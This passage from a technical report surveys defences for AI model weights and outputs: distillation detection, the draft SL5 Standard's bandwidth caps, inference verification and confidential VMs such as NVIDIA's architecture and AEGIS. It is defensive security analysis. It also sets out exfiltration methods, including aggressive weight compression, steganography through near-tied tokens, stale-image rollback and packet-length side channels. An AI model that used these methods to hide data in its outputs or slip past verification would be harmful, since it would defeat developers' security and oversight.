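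These accusations are against Anthropic's competitors and rest on its own attributions, but others have made similar ones. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that Chinese firms had extracted large amounts of data from ChatGPT, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. Exame reports that the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese firms in an alert on 8 September.

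The Alibaba figures show why a per-account quota achieves little. At the peak, 3,500 accounts sending three million requests a day averaged about 860 each. A daily limit of 1,000 per account, which some legitimate businesses would find too low, would have allowed all that traffic if the accounts had shared it evenly. A limit of 100 would have cut it sharply, but the distillers could have opened more accounts. For a quota to work, a provider must first find out which accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods and coordinated timing, according to NDTV. It also tightened identity checks on the kinds of account it considers high-risk, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

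In October 2026, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested distillers were collecting around 90 to 99% less data. The Tribune described the methods in *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning data between accounts, trained a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and used bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests against persistent offenders. It put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the drop is real, ordinary software has had a large success. But Anthropic can only measure the harvesting it detects, so the figure would also look better if a distiller had learned to pass for a normal customer.

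Much of this effort protects Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for distillers. A provider can hold reasoning behind a gate as a privileged output. However, according to Exame, the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba shared a fixed prompt designed to extract the reasoning. When such a prompt works, the model may repeat its reasoning in an ordinary answer. A gate that checks only the type of output would let that answer through, so the provider needs a classifier that examines the content.

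Moving the gate into hardware would not help with any of this. A dedicated chip could enforce a quota of 1,000 requests a day even against an administrator, but the distillers do not need to attack the counter, because each account can stay within its limit and receive only answers it has paid for. The evidence that thousands of accounts belong to one company is in payment records, network addresses and patterns of use, which a counter on the chip cannot access.

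## Physical limits on outgoing data: the SL5 Standard's weight enclave

Distillers collect ordinary answers, which are small and meant to be sent out. Model weights are very large, and a developer can run its whole service without sending them out, so it can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave. If the only cable out of a building carries one megabyte per second, a thief who controls every computer inside still needs about three weeks to send out a two-terabyte file. The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires such a limit.

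### The standard and its authors

The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach level 5 on RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, who gave the FAR.AI talk *Security*, leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip providers. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

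The SL5 Standard is meant to protect against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a developer that followed it fully would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

### What a weight enclave is

A weight enclave is an isolated network inside a single building. It holds the models a developer has chosen for SL5 protection and every machine that has to read their weights, including those used for training, answering requests and studying how the models work internally. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run there.

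The enclaves sit inside the larger SL5 Network, where researchers work and less sensitive models run. This network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An answer that leaves an enclave is therefore still inside a closed network, and a thief has to get the data out of that network too.

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave. The cap must be low enough to make stealing the weights impractically slow, and it must hold even if nobody notices the attempt. Developers should still watch for unusual traffic and hidden messages, but the cap limits the loss if that monitoring fails. The draft does not prescribe a device, though the simplest would be a link whose components cannot transmit faster than the cap. It also does not set a number for the cap. The right threshold depends on the model's size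 and the expected attacker, and the draft lists it as an open question.

This approach assumes that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and the draft says that developers for whom this is untrue need other controls. To keep outputs small, the SL5 Standard suggests removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, sending totals instead of raw results, or moving machines that need a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would then carry out.

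The SL5 Standard focuses mainly on AI companies whose models do research internally, and for them the assumption that legitimate output fits under a bandwidth cap looks safe. If 1,000 researchers each receive a million tokens a day, at roughly four bytes per token, the output totals 4 GB a day, while a cap of 1 MB/s allows 86 GB. The output of a public service with hundreds of millions of users might not fit under the same cap.

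The cap also makes it harder to train one model across several data centres, which involves exchanging enormous amounts of data between them. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect to each other by network, so anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The SL5 Standard acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible. It raises the possibility of exchanging updates by disk once a day, but calls this speculative.

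### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model follows from four quantities. Let S be the size of the weights in bytes and k the factor by which the thief can compress them, so that the thief has to send S/k bytes. Let C be the cap in bytes per second and f the share of the link that the thief can use, so that the stolen data moves at fC bytes per second. Dividing the amount by the speed gives

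T = S / (k f C)

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses a similar formula and adds the risk of detection. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the length of the theft in days. The table below applies both formulas to a 2 TB model behind a 1 MB/s cap, with p = 1%. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any actual developer.

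| Compression k | Share of the link f | Time to steal | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 days | 79% |
| 16 | 1 | 1.4 days | 99% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 145 days | 23% |

The 99% figure overstates what a thief could do. Taking the whole link would block every legitimate answer for a day and a half, which somebody would surely notice. But a developer has to set the cap for its busiest hour, which leaves capacity idle the rest of the time. If legitimate traffic fills 40% of the link on average, a thief can take the other 60% without delaying any answers and finish in 2.4 days. A second limit on the daily total would remove much of that idle capacity.

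C has to include the capacity of every outgoing link. If ten enclaves each hold a copy of the model behind their own 1 MB/s link, a thief who has broken into all ten can copy a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time one link would take.

### How far weights compress

Developers commonly compress models by a factor of two to four to make them cheaper to run. They stop there because the compressed model has to work well and run fast immediately. A thief doesn't need that, so they can compress the model further and repair the lost quality afterwards with some extra training.

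To measure how much difference this makes, Brown and colleagues shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text its developer had used. It lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. They suggest that factors of 100 or more may be possible, because larger models seemed easier to compress. Their evidence for a 70-billion-parameter model is that its weights stayed close to the originals when compressed about 160-fold, which does not show that the stolen model would work. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed about tenfold and retrained much less, answered only 48.5% of the test questions correctly.

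So a compression factor of 16 is reasonable for planning, though it comes from a model far smaller than those most worth stealing. The factor also depends on the starting precision. Brown and colleagues count from 16 bits per parameter, so if the 2 TB file already stores its parameters in 8 bits, compressing it to the same final size would shrink it only eightfold. If 100-fold compression worked, the theft in the table's second row would take under six hours.

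Brown and colleagues also examined defences that alter the weights. They favour a hidden watermark, which takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps the owner prove afterwards where a stolen copy came from.

### Compressing the legitimate answers

Compression can also help the defender. If legitimate answers compress to a tenth of their size, the developer can lower the cap on outgoing data to a tenth of its previous level without turning users away, which raises T tenfold.

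*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of compressing text. Gzip, an ordinary compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce it to about a tenth, because it predicts which tokens are likely to come next and likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. The receiver runs the same model to get the same predictions, and uses them to recover the text exactly. The strongest model stays in the enclave, and a smaller model, with a copy on each side of the boundary, compresses and decompresses the text.

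If users don't need the exact wording, the model can first rewrite its answer more briefly, which reduces the size to about 3%. With the earlier illustrative figures (2 TB, k = 16, f = 1), the effect on the thief would be as follows.

| How the answers travel | Cap | Time to steal | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 MB/s | 1.4 days | Nothing |
| Gzip | 0.33 MB/s | 4.4 days | Nothing |
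| Coding with a language model | 0.1 MB/s | 14 days | Nothing, at the cost of more computing |
| Brief rewrite, then coding | 0.03 MB/s | 48 days | The original wording |

The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, modelled on the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of the small model on the large model's side can generate the same ones. With ten bits, Anthropic's small Haiku model corrected some of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved: 23% to 72% of them on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

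Those figures overstate what the ten bits contribute. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues let Haiku answer its own questions without the large model, and it did nearly as well. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% alone and 23% with help. On algebra, it did slightly better alone. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku solved 67% of those by itself. The less dramatic results in the table are more useful. Most of the gain seems to come from giving the small model time to reconsider. The method is clever, but a developer could not yet use it to replace its model's answers.

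### Limiting what the answers can hide

A thief who controls the server can also hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. If "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, the thief can make the model write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and a customer working with the thief collects the bits. The cap still applies, but the theft can go on for longer because nothing looks wrong.

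*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this. A language model usually picks each token using a random number, and a computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore recalculate which token the server should have picked. In the proposed design, a separate, isolated server does this. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together.

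The recalculation does not always match the server's output, even when the server is honest. Chips round numbers, and small differences in rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The checker therefore scores how plausible each token is for an honest server and flags those that rounding is unlikely to explain. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choices between nearly tied tokens.

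Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for hidden data. If a service sends out about 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The difference matters to a security team because a million checks of honest answers would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

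The scheme needs a checker that the thief does not control. The checker holds its own copy of the weights, so it must sit inside the enclave and be defended too. The thief must also be unable to choose the seeds, or they could try one after another until a legitimate-looking answer happened to encode the bits they wanted to send. The paper also excludes the case in which the model itself, working as designed, reveals its weights.

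In the formula, verification reduces f and compressing legitimate text reduces C, but the two gains mostly don't multiply against a thief who hides data in verified answers. The near-ties leave room for roughly 0.1 hidden bits per token, however compactly the token is sent. If the developer compresses its text tenfold and lowers the cap to match, the link still carries the same number of tokens per second, with the same number of hidden bits. C falls tenfold and f rises tenfold. Text compression does help against a thief who ignores the checker and floods the link. To limit a thief who hides data in verified answers, the developer has to send fewer tokens or leave fewer near-ties.

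### What Anthropic has said about its own controls

Anthropic, which employs co-authors of both Rinberg papers, has reported more about limiting outgoing data than any other developer. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 new security measures, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which it called more experimental than the rest. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Working on the controls had already required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its security team detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

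That goal is weaker than the SL5 Standard's because it depends on someone noticing unusual traffic. Anthropic also didn't specify whether software or hardware enforces the limits. It described security systems that block suspicious traffic after detecting unusual bandwidth use, which sounds like software, though there could also be a hardware cap. Anyone who gains administrator control of the network can raise a software limit, so outsiders can't assume these controls offer more protection than a hardened gateway. Anthropic did not claim that they do, and it placed state programmes that specifically target the company outside the scope of the security standard it was meeting.

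Anthropic also described the controls as a step towards cutting its most important systems off from outside networks, but has since wavered on whether that is practical. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 it listed a small mock research environment with isolated networks among several possible projects, and by April it was exploring a prototype. By May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reported that it had run real workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, without putting a matching effort into physical security. It now plans to run some inference systems, the machines that answer requests, in isolated environments "in the near future".

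The same update describes an inference verification prototype, running on Anthropic's production service, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The project's stated purpose is to detect tampering with a model rather than smuggling one out, but the checks for each are closely related. The October roadmap sets no public goal for bandwidth caps, but this is weak evidence about what the company runs, because Anthropic removes sensitive details before publishing the roadmap.

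### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a different device for the same place on the network. The device is intended for international agreements on AI, where an inspector wants to know that a data centre did no undeclared work and the operator wants to keep its trade secrets. Here the operator is the one suspected of smuggling data, and neither side trusts the other's electronics.

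All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the Secure Gateway Device. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can set freely, since these could carry a hidden message. The replacement values come from random numbers that the two sides produce jointly. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. It then holds the packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.

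Finally, the device computes a hash of the contents and sends the inspector only the hash, while the operator has to keep the contents. Months later, the inspector can pick a hash, demand the matching data and have a secure facility rerun the computation to check whether the output was genuine. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it, give each side a copy of what the other's components send. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

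The device cleans and records traffic but does not cap its volume, and the near-ties remain a large gap. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. They stress that this is a worst case, with every GPU busy and every output under the smuggler's control. The other leaks they consider are much smaller. Faking hardware failures, for instance, would leak about a thousand bits a day.

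The "under three days" estimate and Rinberg and colleagues' "more than 200 days" both use 0.1 bits per token but different volumes of traffic. At four bytes per token, the cluster sends out 1.6 GB of plain text every second. A cap that allows this traffic would also let a 2 TB file out in 21 minutes, so the SL5 Standard's assumption fails for a service of this size. Verification still slows the thief a great deal, but 16-fold compression cuts the three days to a few hours.

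The most promising remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which would remove the near-ties, so an inspector could demand an exact match. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that DeepSeek released in 2026 for this purpose, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers have a Python simulation that handles about 39 Mbit/s, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 Gbit/s. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, and the designers expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the device, and it relies on physical monitoring to rule out hidden radio links or signals sent through the power supply.

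### Why a cap has no place on the ladder

Each of the five tiers places a release gate somewhere in the system, and its security depends on who could corrupt the gate's decisions. A bandwidth cap limits the amount of outgoing data without deciding what may be released, so it needs no policy or customer list and doesn't distinguish answers from pieces of the weights. It sits outside the computers, so it works the same way even if an attacker controls the serving software, the operating system, the hypervisor or the accelerators. Its trusted computing base is the limiter, the walls and the people who guard them. A rate limit built into an accelerator, by contrast, would require trusting the accelerator's maker.

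A plain rate cap resists state rollback better than any gate that counts usage. A link that can't carry more than 1 MB/s keeps no record of past use, so an attacker has no earlier state to restore. The daily total suggested earlier would lose some of this advantage because it needs a counter.

The cap limits every path that runs through the link, including paths nobody thought of, so the debugging log that escapes Das's gate still has to go through the same slow cable as everything else. It does nothing about alternate egress that avoids the link, such as a second cable, a hidden transmitter or a technician who walks out with a disk. An inspector can test the limiter by trying to send data faster than the cap allows, but has to search the building to establish that there is no other way for data to leave.

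The cap also doesn't protect small files. The partner company's 100 log-probability responses contained 8 million numbers, about 32 MB at four bytes each, and would pass through the 1 MB/s link in 32 seconds. The code for a new training method might take no longer. The worst case is an encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Under the SL5 Standard, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks. A thief who copied a disk in transit would need only its key, which could pass through the link in 32 microseconds. The draft therefore requires accelerators to keep their keys in protected storage that the host computer can't read, and that protection does depend on trusting a chip.

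## An attested confidential VM: running a proprietary model on someone else's machines

A bandwidth cap protects weights in a building that the developer controls, but some customers want to run the model in their own. A bank, for example, might want to use the model on its clients' records without sending them to the developer's cloud, but the developer doesn't want to give the bank a weights file that any administrator could copy. NVIDIA's *Introduction* compares the two usual arrangements: a cloud service, which protects only the model, and a model with public weights on the bank's own servers, which protects only the data.

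That introduction is from an NVIDIA reference architecture, a design for other companies to copy, last updated on 1 June 2026. In this design, the model runs inside a confidential VM on the bank's servers. The bank's administrators should be unable to read the weights, and the developer should never see the prompts.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence, which for the bank would go as follows.

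1. The developer builds and signs the guest image, which contains everything the VM will run, from the operating system to the serving software. It encrypts the weights and writes a key-release policy, the conditions a machine must meet to get the decryption key. The key and the policy go into a key management system (KMS) on the bank's premises.
2. The platform operator, perhaps the bank's IT department or a contractor, sets up the server's firmware, switches the GPU to confidential mode and starts the VM from the developer's image.
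3. A verifier sends the VM a fresh random number. A program in the VM collects signed evidence from the processor and from the GPU, which has a boot chain of its own, together with measurements of the image. All of it is bound to that number.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements already approved. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
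5. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the VM over an encrypted channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

Until step 5, the operator has only an encrypted file and a VM that can't use it. The operator can change anything in step 2, but a change that shows up in the measurements prevents the key from being released. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists changes that should have this effect, including a different number of virtual processors and a GPU that is not in confidential mode.

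The same tests check that after a developer disables a key, the model fails to decrypt when the VM starts. A VM that is already running has the weights in memory, and the tests don't require it to stop. A developer who wants to cut off a customer immediately would need another mechanism, because only the operator can switch the machine off.

| Part of the sequence | Who controls it | What they could do wrong |
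|---|---|---|
| Building the image and setting the conditions | Developer | Build an image that leaks the bank's prompts |
| Configuring the server and starting the VM | Platform operator | Refuse to run it; most other changes cost the operator the key |
| Approving evidence and releasing the key | Key-release authority | Send the key to the wrong machine |
| Choosing who sends requests and where answers go | Bank | Send answers or logs to someone who shouldn't have them |

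The key-release authority is whoever runs the verifier, the key broker and the KMS. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version in which the security company Fortanix supplies this software and Canonical, the maker of the Ubuntu operating system, supplies the hypervisor.

### What the VM protects and what it leaves to others

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the VM should prevent a host administrator from reading its memory, taking readable weights off the disk or attaching a debugger. It does not protect against vulnerable software inside the VM, a malicious image from the developer, an application that logs its own inputs and outputs, a corrupt key-release administrator, side channels (clues such as timing that reveal data indirectly) or physical attack. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* says the bank's data is "never exposed to anyone but the data owner", but that can't be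 true if the developer supplies a malicious image.

The exclusion of physical attack matters more here than it would in the developer's own data centre, because the design is meant to put the weights in the bank's building, where the bank's staff can open the servers.

The other large gap is egress. NVIDIA gives the bank control over outgoing connections, logs and log retention. In practice, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, the platform operator and a security team manage the firewall rules and the list of permitted destinations.

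This arrangement suits the bank's data because the bank wants to keep its clients' records in, and the firewall gives it some protection against a malicious image, which the VM does not provide. It suits the weights much less well because the firewall is controlled by the same people the developer wants to keep away from the weights. They can't steal the weights just by opening the firewall, since something inside the VM would also have to send the weights out in readable form. The developer therefore depends on its own code never doing that.

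Suppose the image writes log-probabilities to a debugging log and copies the log to a server outside the VM. The log-probabilities will leak even though the processor encrypts the VM's memory, the GPU signs its evidence, the measurements match and the key broker releases the key. The same image will leak them on every server that runs it, with a valid attestation report each time.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires that logs contain no prompts, responses, keys or model data. Attestation can't establish that an image follows this rule, so someone still has to read the code.

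### A release gate inside the measured code

Suppose the developer adds a release gate to the image, between the serving software and the network, and allows the bank 100 log-probability responses. The gate could be the same program that a hardened gateway runs, but here it is much better protected from the host's administrator. The administrator can't read the log-probabilities in the VM's memory, and can't replace the gate with one that allows more responses, because the new image would have a different measurement and wouldn't get the key. The developer can check the measurement remotely.

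For the gate to support a claim about egress, though, the measurement has to cover more than the gate's own code.

The measurement has to cover the policy. If the gate reads its limit from a file that the operator supplies after the VM has started, the operator can write 10,000 instead of 100 without changing the measurement. NVIDIA has a second version of the architecture for Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. In that version's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the evidence includes the machine, the workload, the runtime policy and the requester's identity. The evidence should also include a release policy.

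It also has to cover every other program in the VM, since any of them might bypass the gate. The developer can configure the guest operating system so that only the gate may open outside connections, and include that configuration in the measured image. The hardened gateway also uses a locked network, but here the restrictions are enforced inside the VM, where the host's administrator can't change them.

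The firewall outside the VM can't replace this inner lock. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* permits outgoing connections only to the key broker, a software registry and an NVIDIA service that supplies data for checking attestations, with attestation logs going to a monitoring system. The list is sensible, but the operator enforces it, and a measurement of the VM doesn't show whether the operator does so. The operator also carries every packet the VM sends and can deliver it anywhere, so the gate has to encrypt each response for a recipient whose identity the measured code can check. The operator then can't read the responses it diverts.

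Finally, the report must show that the VM is not in debug mode. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, warns that if a protected program can decrypt weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE.

Even with all this in the measurement, an intruder who takes over the serving software with a malformed request is inside the protected area and can read the log-probabilities. The inner lock still forces the intruder to break the guest operating system before sending the log-probabilities out by any route except the gate. If the intruder does that and the operator is cooperating, no firewall remains to stop the transfer. The gate's count also needs its own protection, because the operator controls the disk where the VM would have to store it.

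### AEGIS: a relay small enough to read

Reading the code is feasible only if there isn't much of it. A large serving system contains hundreds of thousands of lines, and many of them change every week. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by putting very little in the TEE.

Their system, AEGIS, is a router for AI requests. A router sits between a customer's software and several AI providers, so the customer can use one address and one password for all of them. An ordinary router decrypts everything that passes through it, so its operator can read any passwords in the prompts and can change a command in a model's answer before the customer's computer carries it out.

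AEGIS splits the router in two. Login, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary server. Only the part that handles readable text runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE, and it passes requests and answers along unaltered. A small program on the customer's computer checks the enclave's measurement and sends nothing until the check succeeds.

The list of approved destinations is part of the measured image. The operator's server can ask for a provider by name, but the enclave looks up the address in that list and refuses any name that isn't there. The list had three entries in the version that Xie and colleagues tested, so a hostile operator could choose only among those three. This is close to what a release gate needs, although AEGIS doesn't count responses or distinguish log-probabilities from ordinary text.

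In the tests, four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router failed on AEGIS. One searched the traffic for passwords, and the other three rewrote answers. Traffic recorded on the operator's server contained only encrypted data.

The part of AEGIS that handles readable text is 851 lines long. A broader count puts the whole at 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source router. To test whether customers could realistically check code of this size, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws, one at a time, for two AI coding agents to find. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One of the two flaws Codex missed was a mismatched destination, the kind of flaw that lets data out. The experiment is small, and the researchers present it only as a sign that such code is reviewable.

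AEGIS has two weaknesses as an egress control. The operator's server carries the enclave's network traffic, so AEGIS can't enforce any restriction below the level of the program itself. If a bug in the relay opened an unencrypted connection, nothing else would block it. The operator can also see the size and timing of every encrypted message, which can reveal what the message says. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, describes an attack on commercial assistants that sent one token per encrypted packet. The attackers reconstructed 29% of the responses from the packet lengths alone. Padding messages to a standard size would help, but Xie and colleagues leave it for later.

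### Private Cloud Compute and the limits of keeping nothing

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that Apple devices send to Apple's servers. According to Zhou and colleagues, it combines hardware attestation with stateless processing and published software images. Unlike AEGIS, it runs the model inside the protected system. Like NVIDIA's architecture, it is meant to keep users' data from the server operator, but Apple both operates the servers and supplies the model, roles that NVIDIA's design gives to separate parties.

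With stateless processing, the server keeps nothing about a request after answering it, so an attacker who breaks in later can't find earlier prompts, and backups contain no conversations to leak. Publishing the images lets outside researchers examine the software and know that a server with the matching measurement is running exactly that software.

NVIDIA's architecture requires less openness. NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed software, approved measurements and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code, though riskier deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit. Without either, a bank can use attestation to confirm that it is running the image the developer intended, but not to find out what that image does with its clients' records.

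AEGIS is stateless too, and Xie and colleagues point out that this eliminates the rollback problem, as it does for a plain bandwidth cap. A gate that allows 100 responses can't be stateless because it has to keep count of how many it has released. AEGIS needs usage records for billing, but it keeps them on the operator's server, and Xie and colleagues accept that the operator can roll them back. This does little harm when the operator sends the bills, but it would let the operator evade a limit on its own use.

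### Risks that the design itself introduces

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish risks that come with the technology, such as a processor flaw, from risks a developer introduces by building the system badly. Many of the risks developers introduce concern the decryption key.

They consider three places for the KMS. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, but an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account could edit the policy there and get the key without any attestation. A KMS on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. The third is inside the TEE with the model, so the key never leaves, but this is hard on some confidential VMs because they have no protected permanent storage.

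NVIDIA's sequence uses none of these, because its KMS is on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that anyone other than the model's owner who controls the KMS, and is restrained only by software policies, can decrypt the weights once they have the encrypted file. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the things its design doesn't protect against. The bank has the encrypted file, so if its own staff can change the policy, the security of the weights depends largely on their honesty. A developer should therefore ask who administers the KMS before asking about processors.

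A developer that followed the design guide exactly would miss two of RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. RAND wants a TEE that resists physical attack and a weight-encryption key that never exists outside the TEE. NVIDIA excludes physical attack from its claims about the architecture, which fetches the key from a separate service.

An attacker can also exploit old software. Suppose the developer finds a serious bug in the January image and replaces it in February. If the January measurement stays on the approved list, an attacker can start the January image, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and use the bug to take the weights. This resembles firmware rollback, except that the attacker brings back an old version of the developer's own program. The fix is simple, but the developer has to remember to remove the measurement of every image it retires. NVIDIA's acceptance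 tests include a check that retired keys no longer work, which helps if the developer changes the key along with the image.

The party that compiles the image could add something to it, even if the bank and the developer have both read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's best solution is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time. One party builds and publishes the image, and the others rebuild it and compare the results. AEGIS does this and also records each release in a public log, so the operator can't quietly give one customer a different version. The guide also recommends a general-purpose program that loads whatever model it receives and contains no secrets of its own, so that everyone can inspect it and it rarely needs to change.

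A developer can easily follow some of the guide's advice, such as logging every use of the key and keeping the KMS offline except when a VM needs to start. NVIDIA's sequence uses the key only at startup, so keeping the KMS offline should cause little inconvenience except after a crash.

None of these measures protects a copy of the weights outside the system. Unless the developer also trains the model in a TEE, readable weights exist on the training servers, and perhaps in backups, before step 1 of the sequence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying these readable copies after encryption if the model is dangerous enough to justify it.

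### What it costs to run

Confidential computing slows a model down mainly because data must be encrypted as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. In one mode of NVIDIA's B200 chip, the encrypted data passes in both directions through a staging area called a "bounce buffer". Calculation on the GPU is much less affected. A large model with a long prompt does a lot of calculation for each byte it transfers, so it should lose less speed than a small model with a short prompt.

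The published figures mostly fit this. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100. In that study, the loss was below 7% for most queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. NVIDIA tested its newer Blackwell Ultra chips with Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, at 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
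|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% less throughput |
| Study cited by Zhou and colleagues | Hopper GPU | Most language-model queries | Under 7% |
| Xie and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclave, two virtual processors | Relaying a small request, no model | 2.0 milliseconds |

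By NVIDIA's worst figure, a service that needed 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 1,081 with it. The extra GPUs are a real expense for a large provider, but a small one compared with losing the model.

AEGIS takes 5.7 milliseconds to relay a small request, compared with 3.7 without a TEE. A 4 MB request takes 183 milliseconds because the enclave has to encrypt and copy every byte. Most text prompts are much smaller, but a request with images could reach that size.

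These data are still limited. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its table covers one model on one kind of server. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that nearly all earlier public measurements used a single Hopper GPU, whereas the largest models need many GPUs working together. They published what they believe are the first public benchmarks for Blackwell. They work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services and so has an interest in the results, but any slowdown also affects everything Tinfoil serves.

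### Which accelerators offer it

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Kubernetes architecture list support for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. A confidential VM can use a single GPU of any of these types, or several H100s, H200s or B200s. Using several H100s or H200s requires a mode called Protected PCIe. The server also needs an AMD CPU with SEV-SNP or an Intel CPU with TDX.

Either all the GPUs in a server run in confidential mode or none do, and a VM that uses more than one GPU must use every GPU in the server. A data centre operator therefore can't reserve half of an eight-GPU machine for a protected model and rent out the rest as ordinary capacity.

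NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports, for example, that Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Apple plans to use NVIDIA GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own customers, but they show that this tier has moved beyond demonstrations.

An accelerator without its own confidential mode can still work with a TEE on the main processor. The developer attaches the chip to the confidential VM and blocks everyone else's access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

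### When the provider won't open its attestation

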